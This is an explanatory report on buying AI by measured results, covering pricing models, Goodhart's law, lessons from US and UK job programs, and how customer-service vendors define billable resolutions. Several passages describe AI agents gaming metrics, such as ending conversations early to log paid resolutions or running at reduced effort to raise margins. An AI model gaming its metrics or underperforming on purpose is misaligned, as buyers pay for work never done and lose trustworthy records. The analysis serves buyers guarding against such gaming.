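# Choosing and paying for AI by measured results, and how the measures get gamed

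## What it means to buy AI by its results

Buying AI by its results means that a business or public body uses measured results to choose a supplier, to decide what to pay, or both. A hospital might give its contract to whichever system scores best at reading a set of scans. A retailer might pay for a customer-service chatbot only when it solves a customer's problem.

The practice has grown along with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, such as finding a customer's order, checking the returns policy and issuing a refund. Older software left the user to produce the result, whereas an agent either completes the refund or fails to, so the buyer and supplier can count completed refunds.

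The buyer wants an outcome, a change in the world such as a customer no longer having a problem. Because the contract has to be based on something recorded, it uses a metric, a number that stands in for the outcome but never quite matches it. In customer service the usual metric is the resolution, a conversation that the contract counts as solved by the AI without a human, though the exact definition varies by contract. A customer who gives up and closes the window may leave the same record as a satisfied one. Gaming is raising the metric in ways that do not improve the outcome, or that harm it.

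### Selecting and paying

When a buyer uses a metric for selection, the supplier with the best score wins the contract. The score usually comes from a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers) or from a trial on the buyer's own past cases. The score matters only before the contract is signed, so suppliers have a strong incentive to do their best on those tasks at that time. A misleading score can leave the buyer with the wrong system for the length of the contract.

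When the metric determines payment, the supplier earns a fee for each recorded result. Results are counted during live work, perhaps thousands of times a month, and often in the supplier's own logs. One wrong entry may cost the buyer only a dollar. But the supplier can see which conversations earn money and adjust its product every week, which isn't possible with a test that is already over.

A company can choose an AI supplier by its benchmark scores and pay a flat fee, or choose one by its reputation and pay according to results. The term "outcome-based pricing" refers only to the payment method, in which the fee is due when the agreed result is recorded.

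### Four ways to charge

Much business software is priced per seat, with a subscription for each employee who uses it. Usage-based pricing, also called consumption-based pricing, charges for the amount of AI work whatever the result. The unit may be a conversation, a call to the model, or a token, a short fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only for agreed results. Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, charges when its agent resolves a case and nothing when a person has to take over, according to its co-founder Bret Taylor in Exame's *O fim da cobrança por tokens?* (2026). Hybrid contracts mix these methods. The data-analysis company Palantir combines a fixed fee with charges for use and for business results, as 董 reports in *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”*.

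The difference shows when the AI fails. Suppose a retailer sends 1,000 conversations a month to an AI agent, and each one costs the supplier 40 cents in computing, or $400 in all. The agent solves 600 of them in a good month and 300 in a bad one. The prices below are invented, and set so that every contract costs the retailer $720 in the good month.

| Pricing | Terms | Bill, 600 solved | Bill, 300 solved | Supplier's margin, 300 solved |
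|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-seat | 12 seats at $60 | $720 | $720 | $320 |
| Usage-based | $0.72 per conversation | $720 | $720 | $320 |
| Outcome-based | $1.20 per resolution | $720 | $360 | −$40 |
| Hybrid | $360 fixed, plus $0.60 per resolution | $720 | $540 | $140 |

With per-seat pricing, the retailer pays the same and gets half as much for it, though the supplier covers the computing if the agent tries again. With usage-based pricing, the retailer pays 72 cents for each failure and pays again for each retry that counts as new usage. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of software companies by an investment firm, describes a workflow that was budgeted at ten cents a run but cost more than $1.50 as the agents retried and corrected themselves. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* (2026), a summary of the same survey, reports that 84% of companies with consumption pricing pass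 at least some of the token bill to customers.

The supplier bears the 40-cent loss under outcome-based pricing and shares it with the retailer under the hybrid contract. The retailer still has to pay its own staff to finish what the AI could not under all four contracts.

The buyer still pays for failures indirectly, because the supplier builds them into the price. Computing costs the supplier 67 cents per resolution if there are 600 resolutions, but $1.33, more than the fee, if there are only 300. Suppliers do sometimes charge less than their costs. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that the software company Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution for its support agent Fin while expecting each to cost $1.21. Intercom's chief executive says that Fin later reached the margins of ordinary software. A buyer offered a price below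 cost should ask how the supplier plans to close the gap, because it could cut its computing costs, but it could also raise the price or count resolutions more loosely.

### Principal, agent and moral hazard

Economists describe this kind of purchase as a relation between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it at some cost to itself. In this sense, which predates AI agents, the agent is the supplier, or the supplier and its AI system together. Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot see how much effort or quality the agent puts in, so the agent can gain by putting in less.

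*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies the idea to a user who asks an AI provider for a summary of medical records. The provider sends the request to one of several models, and the user does not see which. Stronger models cost more to run, so a provider that charges a flat subscription saves money by using a weaker one. A provider that charges by the token earns more from wordy answers.

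Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen offer preliminary evidence that AI systems or their makers respond to such incentives. They cite a decline in how Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, handled complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as behavior that raised the provider's profit. This is weak evidence of motive, because the changes were also meant to produce faster answers, and because using fewer tokens raises the provider's margin on flat-fee customers but lowers the bill of anyone who pays by the token. The case does illustrate how much a product's quality can change under the same name.

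Paying by the token gives the buyer no protection against bad work. The FedScoop opinion piece *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, by former US Defense Department official Savan Kong, cites a case CNN reported. A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program, and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked closely at the intelligence report. Kong points out that under a per-token contract, the wrong report costs the same per token as a correct one.

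Payment by results is the standard economic answer to moral hazard. A supplier that earns nothing from a failure has a reason to use the better model, if the fee is large enough to cover the extra cost. But someone must then judge the work, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that evaluation is noisy, costly and often done by another AI. The buyer still can't observe the supplier's effort and now depends on a metric, which the supplier gains from meeting as cheaply as it can.

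### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized a simpler version in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. It considers a decision-maker who cannot act directly on the true goal, *G*, and so accepts only options that score at least *c* on a metric, *M*. For a buyer of AI, *G* is the outcome and *c* might be the score that wins the contract.

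The regressional variant requires only random error. If *M* equals *G* plus noise, the options with the highest *M* tend to be lucky as well as good, so their *G* tends to fall short of their score. Suppose ten suppliers' agents would each solve 60% of a company's conversations in the long run. The company tests each agent on a separate random sample of 200. Chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best of the ten will on average score about 65%. The company signs with the winner and gets 60%, even though nobody has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. Where suppliers differ in quality, the top scorer is still the best bet, but the company should expect a lower rate than the score.

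Extremal failures happen when a buyer chooses an option far outside the range in which they learned to trust the metric. The buyer's rule may have been a simplification that fitted ordinary cases, or the relationship between the metric and what the buyer wants may change beyond some point. Suppose a company's human staff take between four and ten minutes on a call, and the quicker ones have happier customers. The company therefore buys the AI agent with the shortest handling time, forty seconds. The agent may be ending conversations before customers have explained what is wrong.

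In both of these cases the buyer only picks from what is on offer. In the causal variant, the buyer intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on training language models, gives the example of answer length, which may go along with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good. A buyer of AI-written market research who therefore demanded at least 3,000 words would get longer reports, but not better ones. Intervening partway along a causal chain can have the same effect. A customer whose problem is solved does not ask for a human, so the system logs a resolution. If the company hides the button for reaching a human, logged resolutions go up but the number of solved problems does not change.

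The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. Sometimes that party knows which metric the decision-maker will use. For example, a supplier can train its system on the questions of a benchmark that buyers are likely to consult. It can also enter twenty slightly different versions in a trial so that one may come out on top by luck, which makes the regressional error worse. In other cases the decision-maker creates the motive by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call these cobra effects, after a story, which they treat as possibly legend, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Kong describes a similar case in aircraft maintenance. If the Air Force paid an AI vendor for each part failure it predicted, the vendor would gain by flagging more parts, and mechanics would remove good parts from aircraft.

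How much damage follows depends on the kind of error in the metric. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between metric and goal is very large, with long-tailed distributions favoring the strong form. On this account, a support metric that is usually a little off would be less dangerous than one that is nearly always right but occasionally counts an ignored fraud report as a success.

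### How common the practice is

Outcome-based pricing is a minority practice but has grown quickly. In ICONIQ's survey of about 305 executives at software companies building AI products in the second quarter of 2026, 23% of the companies used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. Consumption-based pricing rose from 35% to 42% over the same period, while subscriptions held almost steady at 57%. The shares add up to more than 100% because companies use 1.7 pricing models on average. SaaStr's *The Execution Era of AI*, which covers the previous edition of the survey, puts the outcome-based share at 2% in the second quarter of 2025 and reports that 37% of companies planned to change their AI pricing within a year.

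These figures describe what sellers offer, not how much money changes hands on such terms, and a company with one outcome-based contract may count the same as a company with hundreds. Even for a true random sample of 305, the margin of error on the 23% would be nearly five points either way, so the latest rise could be partly due to chance. The jump from 2% to 18% is much too large to be explained by chance, although a change in the respondents or the wording could account for part of it.

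Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, said at its annual conference that it would charge only for interactions its AI had resolved, and that another of its AI models would check each one, according to TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes*.

Less is public about the largest companies. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported at the end of August 2026 that OpenAI had begun to let some major customers pay this way for tasks such as handling support requests. The report relied on an unnamed source, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026) notes. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has since confirmed the general direction, telling a conference on September 7 that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes, according to The Straits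 Times' *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. Her reported remarks include no prices or definition of a completed task. Taylor, OpenAI's chairman and Sierra's co-founder, predicted in October that payment by results would become the basis of the AI business, a forecast in which he has an obvious commercial interest.

PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that Salesforce, the largest company in customer relationship software, negotiates custom contracts for its Agentforce agents in which the charge can depend on how much the AI raises revenue or cuts costs. Chief executive Marc Benioff told investors in August that customers wanted to buy and price in different ways. According to 董, he also said Salesforce would like to charge $2 for earning a customer $20 or $40, whereas a supplier today might charge $2 for a number of completed calls. Neither account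 names a customer or gives the terms of a contract. 董 also reports that the coding company Cognition has promised business customers credits of up to $10 million if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than they paid.

The US government has recently moved toward paying for AI models by usage. Federal agencies now buy ChatGPT by the token under a 27-month agreement, Kong writes, although an April 2026 executive order makes fixed-price contracts with performance-based terms the preferred method of procurement. In September, the Pentagon's AI office started a pilot that pays AI vendors only for costs they eliminate. Kong looked for a government agreement that bases the price of model access on the results the model produces, and found none.

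## Deciding whether to pay by results

Governments paid for results in public services for decades before AI suppliers offered such terms. Their experience suggests that paying by results needs five conditions to work: the buyer can observe the result, the result arrives soon enough to bill, the buyer can trace it to the supplier's work, it is hard to fake, and the rare failures are not catastrophic. Most of the evidence comes from two large job programs, one American and one British.

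### Two job programs

The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for disadvantaged people through more than 620 local centers. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the Department of Labor let the centers decide whom to admit and how to train them, and judged the centers by results. In the early years, the most important metric was the share of people who had a job on the day they officially left the program. If a center's standard was 64% and it reached 65%, it received a larger budget the next year. These rewards were modest, so the centers had less reason to game the metric than a company whose whole fee depends on it.

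The UK's Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, put far more money at stake. According to *The Work Programme* (2014), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, 18 main contractors held 40 contracts to help long-term unemployed people find work. The government expected to refer 2.1 million people at a cost of £2.8 billion. Contractors chose their own methods. According to *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015), they received a small fee for taking a person on (until 2014), a main payment once that person had worked for three or six months, and further payments every four weeks for up to two years while the job lasted.

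### Observing the result

The British government miscounted jobs when it paid contractors by results, even though a job is easier to observe than most outcomes. The National Audit Office reports that by March 2014 the Department for Work and Pensions had lost an estimated £11 million on payments for continued employment that it could not confirm. Tax records also suggested that contractors had never claimed for about 26,000 people who did find lasting work, which would have added 9% to the 296,000 recorded successes.

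The department then used these counts in a flawed performance measure that varied with the number of people it referred. As a result, all 40 contracts were likely to qualify for bonuses in 2014–15, at a cost of £31 million. The department estimated that the bonuses would have totalled £6 million under an accurate measure.

A buyer of AI should ask whether its own systems record the result or only the supplier's do. For example, a bank's ledger shows whether a refund went out, but no system directly shows whether a customer understands a bill.

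### Short-run measures and long-run effects

Job training is supposed to raise people's earnings for years, but a government cannot wait years to reward a training center. The American program therefore judged centers by trainees' employment and wages when they left, and later switched to their employment and earnings three months after leaving. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) tested whether these early measures predicted the lasting benefit.

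They used an experiment at 16 of the centers, where researchers had randomly assigned accepted applicants either to the program or to a control group that could not use it for 18 months. Surveys recorded earnings and employment for 18 months after assignment, and for 30 months in a smaller random sample. The difference between the groups gives the average effect of training, but not the effect on a particular person, because no one can observe what that person would have earned without it. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as education, age and recent employment. They then checked whether the subgroups that scored best on the early measures also gained most from training.

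Early measures were mostly poor guides to the longer-run effects of training. Heckman and colleagues ran 32 comparisons, covering four early measures and four longer-run effects for men and women separately. No early measure explained more than 13% of the variation in benefit between subgroups, and in many comparisons better early results went with smaller benefits. Among women, each extra dollar of hourly wage at exit went with a $578 smaller effect of training on 18-month earnings, although chance could explain that figure. For men, employment rates were a somewhat better guide. Measuring three months after exit usually made the predictions worse.

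The 16 centers were volunteers, and the estimates for small subgroups were imprecise, which makes any relationship look weaker. But four of the six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review reached much the same conclusion, and two had mixed results. The most favorable study looked at a program that trained similar people for one occupation, home health aide. Early metrics may be more trustworthy when the work and the cases are uniform, as in some tasks that companies give to AI.

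Accurate measurement was possible, but Courty and Marschke report that the experiment took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

### Tracing the result to the supplier

The American centers got credit for everyone who left with a job, including people who would have found one anyway. The Department of Labor tried to correct for this by adjusting each center's standard to account for local unemployment and the kinds of people the center served. It hoped that any performance above the predicted level would be due to the center's work.

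The British contracts also paid contractors when people found jobs, whether or not the contractor's help had made the difference. In 2014 the National Audit Office found that results for the main group of jobseekers were about the same as under earlier programs, at roughly 2% lower cost. It urged the department to use control groups, as did the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme*.

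A better answer came only after the program had closed. The Department for Work and Pensions' *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020* compared people who became eligible before the program ended with similar people who would have become eligible afterwards. Over two years, participants spent 46 more days in work and off benefits, and 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits. Each pound spent returned an estimated £1.50 to the public finances (range £1.00 to £2.01).

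This is good evidence that a program paid by results can help people. However, according to FE News, it covers only claimants aged 25 and over who had been looking for work for a year, so it leaves out the people the program served worst. It also does not isolate the effect of the payment method, since the same contractors might have done as well for a fixed fee. A company buying AI can usually find out sooner whether the system helps, because it can leave the system switched off for a random share of cases and compare the results.

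### How centers timed their results

Training had no natural end date, so somebody had to decide when a person had left the program. Under the American program's predecessor, local staff made that decision freely, and some kept unsuccessful trainees enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them. In response, the Department of Labor required centers to close a case after 90 days without training.

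Courty and Marschke found that centers then used the 90 days to improve their numbers. If a person had a job when training ended, the center closed the case at once, before the job could fall through. If not, it waited and closed the case on the day the person found work or when the 90 days ran out. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing alone raised the reported employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

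Each center could also use the waiting cases to adjust its reported employment rate at the end of the year. Let *N* be the number of cases already closed, *E* the number of those people with jobs, and *S* the required employment rate. The center can close *E*/*S* − *N* more cases as failures and still meet its standard. Suppose that *S* is 64%, that 66 of 100 people have jobs, and that ten unemployed people are waiting. The formula gives 3.1, so the center reports three failures now and carries seven into the next year. A center with 75 successes can report all ten and still pass. One with 60 has already missed the standard, so it also reports all ten and starts the next year without them. Courty and Marschke found in the data that centers closed such cases sooner when they were far above or far below the standard.

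The gaming seems to have used up time that would otherwise have gone into training. Centers that gamed more produced smaller gains in earnings, though this could partly reflect bad management, which might cause both gaming and poor training. People who trained in June, the last month of the program year, also gained less than others. If every center had inflated its rate by the same known amount, the department could have offset the inflation by raising the standard, but that would not have restored the lost training time.

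In 1990 the department moved the main measurement to three months after exit. Courty and Marschke surveyed 13 of the 16 centers from the experiment. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said staff had begun to monitor people until the new measurement date. Some centers paid for childcare, transport or clothing during those months, and staff pressed employers to keep people on. All the administrators said contact stopped after the third month. Some of this help may have had lasting value, but the measurement date determined its timing.

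Faking a result took these centers a fair amount of work, because staff had to follow each person and choose a date. Ending a conversation early takes an AI agent almost no work and can earn its supplier $1.20 under the retailer's contract described earlier. The supplier can also make the agent do this in every conversation at once.

### Cream-skimming and parking

Cream-skimming is taking the easy cases and avoiding the hard ones to score well. A supplier that cannot refuse hard cases can still neglect them, which researchers on job programs call parking.

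The British department tried to prevent both. It assigned people at random to the contractors in each area, so contractors could not pick their clients. It also sorted people into nine payment groups and offered more for those it expected to be harder to place. But it based the groups mainly on the benefit each person received. Carter and Whitworth point out that people on the same benefit differed widely in how likely they were to find work, but the contractor earned the same fee for each. The minister responsible wanted groups that were simple to administer and left no room for dispute.

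Contractors made their own, finer distinctions among clients. One subcontractor quoted by Carter and Whitworth described a traffic-light system: staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week and "amber" ones about once a fortnight, while a "red" client might get a phone call once a month. The Institute for Employment Studies' *The Work Programme* also found that the clients contractors judged hardest to help saw advisers less often and had little chance of referral to specialist support.

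The National Audit Office's figures fit this account. Contractors planned to spend 54% less on each person in the harder groups than they had promised in their bids. Of the people who had completed the program while claiming Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work, 11% achieved a job outcome. The department had expected 22%, and the rate in earlier programs was 12%. Neglect does not explain the whole shortfall, because the department accepted that its target had been too high and had begun to refer people who were further from being able to work. Contractors were also short of money because fewer successes meant fewer fees. This is a weakness of payment by results itself, since hard cases need upfront spending that the contractor may never earn back.

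Cream-skimming does not always waste money. In the American experiment, Heckman and colleagues estimated that women between the 20th and 90th percentiles of earnings all gained around $800 from training over 18 months, assuming that training did not change people's rank order. A center that picked the stronger candidates among them therefore lost little overall benefit, and the objection is mainly about fairness. A company that buys a support agent bears a more direct cost, because if the agent solves the simple questions and passes on the rest, the company pays a fee for the cheap work and still employs people for the expensive work.

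Paying more for hard cases can help. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that American centers enrolled more of the weaker members of a particular subgroup when the reward for serving that subgroup rose. Making the whole fee depend on results seems to have the opposite effect. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied Dutch contracts that did this and found more job placements among people who were already easy to employ, but their jobs did not last longer.

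### Rare failures

Under a simple outcome-based contract, a supplier loses at most its fee for a case that goes wrong. Suppose a supplier earns $5 for each decision its AI system makes, and one decision in 10,000 goes wrong in a way that costs somebody $200,000. The harm averages $20 per decision, four times the fee, but the supplier loses an average of only a twentieth of a cent per decision in fees. Unless the contract or the law makes the supplier liable for the damage, it has almost no financial reason to prevent these errors.

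The job programs are a mild test of this condition, because a person whom a contractor fails to place usually ends up no worse off than before. Health care is a stronger test. Courty and Marschke's chapter describes a study of public report cards rating US health care providers. After the cards appeared, providers shifted toward less severely ill patients, and the researchers concluded that the policy had done harm overall. The cards affected reputations rather than fees, but they gave providers a similar motive to avoid very sick patients, who could only hurt their scores.

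### The case for outcome contracts, and agencies' capacity to run them

Defenders of outcome contracts argue that these failures come from treating the contract as a finished document. The Federation of American Scientists' *Outcome-Based Contracting Reorients Government IT Acquisition Around Public Value and Mission Results* proposes that the government define the problem, contractors suggest and refine solutions, and both sides adjust the work when performance falls short. On this view, metrics should guide decisions as well as check compliance.

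The American history supports part of this argument. The Department of Labor discovered each loophole only after the centers had begun using it, and Courty and Marschke conclude that officials have to develop such metrics by trial and error. The department's corrections could also backfire. It dropped a measure of cost per successful placement because officials believed it discouraged long training. Centers then offered more classroom vocational training, which turned out to raise earnings the least of the main types of training.

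Revision also takes time and bargaining power. The British department changed its contracts more than 30 times, which by its own estimate avoided about £40 million in costs. When it wanted to drop one poor performer, the contractor had not technically breached the flawed performance measure, so the department had to use a voluntary break clause and negotiate the cost of leaving. A supplier that helps rewrite a metric has a stake in the new one, and it usually knows the data better than the buyer does.

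Finkenstadt and Cummins's *Outcome-Based Contracting in U.S. Government* (2026), a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, sees potential in these contracts but says success depends on preparation and institutional maturity. Agencies first need trust, governance and data, according to Washington Technology's coverage of the report, *Outcome-based strategies must come before outcome-based contracts* (2026). Finkenstadt and Cummins's related slides, *Outcome-based Contracting* (2026), say the federal acquisition workforce lacks the clear definitions, practical guidance and institutional infrastructure to pay for outcomes. An agency without reliable records from before the contract would struggle to show what the supplier had changed.

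Federal policy nonetheless favors buying by performance, as in the April 2026 executive order. In Memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget asks agencies to track how well the AI they buy performs. A broader overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, is meant to give contracting officers more flexibility. Tracking performance is easier than paying for it, because an agency can track an error rate with a rough estimate from a sample, but to pay for each correct decision it needs a count that both sides accept.

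### Four purchases

*Password resets* suit payment by results well. The company's own login system shows within minutes whether an employee got back in. The company also knows how many resets its help desk used to handle, so it can notice if the agent starts prompting people to change passwords they hadn't forgotten. But an impostor could persuade the agent to reset someone else's password, and the log would still show a success. The company should therefore set the identity check itself and make the supplier liable for breaches, because withholding the fee for one reset is too small a penalty to be a deterrent.

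*Code changes* vary more in how well they suit payment by results. Suppose a company wants to move 400 small programs to a newer version of a programming language. It already has tests for each program and can prevent the AI from editing them. A fee per converted program is reasonable because the programs are similar and the company controls the tests, although it should still review the work for security flaws that the tests would miss. New features are a poor fit because a fee for each accepted change would encourage the supplier to split one change into five, and a design mistake may not surface until long after the invoice.

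*Tutoring* has most of the problems of job training. Students learn during the year with or without the AI, the benefit that parents and schools care about comes late, and a supplier paid for high scores gains most from students who were already doing well. Paying for improvement instead of the final score would reduce the last problem, but the test would still influence what is taught. Courty and Marschke's chapter cites research on Chicago's public school system, which began holding schools accountable for test results in 1996–97. Math and reading scores rose sharply, but teachers placed more children in special education and gave less attention to science and social studies. A school would do better to pay a fixed price and decide on renewal after comparing students who had the tutor with similar students who did not.

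*Benefit decisions* are the least suitable for payment by results. A single error can leave a family unable to pay its rent. An agency can count decisions immediately, but it may not learn that one was wrong until someone appeals, and a person wrongly refused may never appeal. Paying per decision encourages the supplier to rush, and paying a share of the money saved encourages it to refuse claims. Medicare pays a share of savings to companies that use AI to review requests for certain treatments. A benefits agency could instead pay a fixed price and have its own staff decide a random sample of cases again, including refusals that nobody challenged.

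## Defining the result that will be counted

A buyer that pays by results must write down what counts as a result. The effect of the wording is easy to see in customer service, where the main suppliers publish their rules. All of them charge for a "resolution", but the buyer can be charged for a conversation under one supplier's rules that would be free under another's.

### What four suppliers charge for

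The table compares Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, with Zendesk, HubSpot (a maker of marketing and sales software) and Salesforce. Salesforce (2026) announced in June that it would buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, which would put two of the four definitions under one owner. Salesforce's rules apply to Help Agent, a support agent it launched in July. Martin, who reports the rules in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, got them from Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive.

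| Supplier | Price per resolution | If the customer goes silent | If a person takes over | If the customer comes back | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | Counts after 24 hours | Free if the customer asks for a person; $0.99 if the buyer's own procedure ends in a handoff | Fin cancels the charge if it is the same conversation | Fin's software, by rule |
| Zendesk | Negotiated | Counts after 72 hours if an AI model approves the transcript | Free | A follow-up within 72 hours blocks the charge | Zendesk's AI model |
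| HubSpot | $0.50 | Counts after 72 hours | Free only if the customer set off the transfer | No change after 72 hours | HubSpot's software, by rule |
| Salesforce | $2.00 | Counts after two hours, or ten minutes by phone | Free unless the customer's last feedback was positive | Only events within the session matter | Salesforce's software, by rule |

Fin's charge for a handoff depends on where the buyer wrote the instruction. A buyer can set up a Procedure, a scripted task such as collecting the details of a damaged parcel, that ends by passing the customer to staff. Fin charges $0.99 when its agent completes the Procedure. If the buyer puts the same transfer rule in its general escalation settings, the transfer is free. The collected details may well be worth the charge, but a buyer that expects to pay only for cases its staff never touch should check where its transfer rules are set.

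HubSpot used to charge $1 per conversation whatever the result. In April 2026 it switched to $0.50 per resolved conversation. HubSpot puts its agent's resolution rate at 65%, so the bill for 1,000 conversations should fall from $1,000 to $325. HubSpot has since loosened its definition of a resolved conversation. In April, HubSpot's *Analyze customer agent's performance* excluded any conversation that went to a human within 72 hours, for any reason. By late August, it excluded only those in which the customer had asked for a person or set off a transfer rule. A conversation can now count as resolved even if an employee took over because the agent was struggling. HubSpot wrote this definition for its performance reports, and its rate sheet lists the billed item only as "Resolve one conversation", so a buyer should get written confirmation that the same definition applies to billing.

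Salesforce counts a resolution when the customer and the AI agent have exchanged at least two turns, the customer's last feedback was not explicitly negative, and the customer either did not go on to a human or gave explicitly positive feedback. Its launch announcement promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Under the rules Raje gave Martin, the promise holds only if the customer complains or asks for a person before leaving. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje answered that Salesforce cannot see why customers leave or what they do next.

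The flat $2 is also the same for easy and hard requests. In an example from Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, an order-status request costs 20 cents when the buyer pays for each action the agent takes. The same request costs $2 when Help Agent resolves it, although that price includes the data queries behind the answer.

In early 2025, Zendesk's *Plans and pricing* listed $1.50 for each resolution bought in advance and $2 for each one beyond that. Zendesk refers customers on its new pricing model to its sales staff for the price of a resolution. These customers get a monthly allowance of $2 to $10 per employee seat. Once the allowance runs out, the AI agent keeps working and Zendesk bills for the excess, unless the buyer has changed the default setting.

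### Why silence looks like success

Customers often leave without a word, whether they are satisfied or have given up. Suppliers have a fair reason to count some of these silent departures as successes, because if they charged only when customers said thank you, they would do a lot of useful work for free.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company and Vendor A's agent solves 420 of their problems. Of the other 580, 300 ask for a person and 280 give up. Vendor A counts every customer who did not ask for a person as a resolution, so it reports 700.

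Fin says it charges when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer. It advises buyers to set rules that pass customers to staff when the agent detects frustration, and it does not charge for those transfers. This helps with customers who show their annoyance in writing.

A longer wait gives customers more time to return, and the waiting periods vary widely. Zendesk now advertises a 72-hour window, but until May 2026 it evaluated conversations with its advanced messaging agents two hours after the first message unless the buyer chose a longer period, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. Even 72 hours is too short for many problems. If an agent promises a refund within five working days and never sends it, the customer has no reason to complain until the sixth, when the waiting periods at HubSpot, Salesforce and Zendesk would all have ended.

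Fin's rule suits this case better because it cancels the charge even in a later billing period. However, the rule covers a customer who returns to the same conversation, and many people with a missing refund would start a new chat or call instead. The older Zendesk rules counted one person's visits through different channels or devices as separate interactions, so a single problem could produce two resolutions.

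Reopened cases can also leave a false record. A customer complained on Zendesk's user forum that a case kept its AI-resolution label after someone reopened it and a human gave the final answer (*Tag ai_agent_automated_resolution on tickets initially reported as resolved by a requester*, 2025).

### The cost of a case that was really solved

Suppose now that the company is choosing between Vendor A and a stricter competitor, Vendor B, and has tried each on 1,000 similar conversations.

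| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| List price per resolution | $0.99 | $1.50 |
| Conversations counted | 700 | 500 |
| Bill | $693 | $750 |
| Counted cases that were solved | 420 | 475 |
| Share of counted cases that were solved | 60% | 95% |
| Cost per solved case | $1.65 | $1.58 |

Vendor A has the lower list price and a reported resolution rate of 70% against 50%, but each case it solves costs more. The buyer can find the true cost by dividing the list price by the share of counted cases that were really solved:

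$0.99 ÷ 0.60 = $1.65, and $1.50 ÷ 0.95 = $1.58.

The seven-cent gap is small. Vendor A would be cheaper if 63% of its counted cases were genuine. A company that estimated that share by checking a random sample of 200 cases would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it could not be sure which vendor charges less per solved case.

The better argument for Vendor B is that it leaves less work to do. Vendor A leaves 580 problems unsolved and Vendor B leaves 525. If each one eventually takes $6 of an employee's time, the total cost is $4,173 with Vendor A and $3,900 with Vendor B. Vendor A's failures will also be harder for the company to find, since 280 of those customers appear in its records as satisfied, compared with 25 for Vendor B.

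### What an AI check can and cannot add

To deal with the problem of silence, Zendesk has a language model read each transcript after the 72 hours. If the model finds that the agent resolved the request satisfactorily, the conversation becomes a "verified resolution" and Zendesk charges for it. If not, it becomes a "contained resolution", which is free. The software company Atlassian has a similar rule. According to Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*, its agent must give a complete answer and a language model must judge the case resolved. Atlassian's *Manage usage for AI agent resolutions* gives the price as $1.

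Such a check can catch failures that are visible in the text. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* describes a customer who wants to cancel a flight for a refund and gets a message saying that bookings can be managed in the account settings. If the customer then left, a rule based on silence would count that conversation as resolved, but a model that reads it should detect that nobody canceled the flight.

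The model has much less evidence of failure when the agent gives a clear, polite and wrong answer. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days and its agent tells a customer that the limit is 60. The customer says thanks and leaves, so the transcript looks like good service even if the shop later refuses the return. Zendesk's documentation describes an evaluation of the conversation's text, which would not show whether a refund arrived or whether the customer tried the suggested repair and failed. This evidence does not support the promise in Zendesk's marketing that buyers never pay for abandoned chats, because a customer who abandons a chat after a plausible answer can look just like one who got what they needed.

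Zendesk also runs the model that determines its own income. It loses revenue whenever a conversation fails, and it shows buyers each conversation's tier and the reason for it, so they can look for bad decisions. Buyers would still do better to connect the check to their own order and refund records and have their staff review a random sample.

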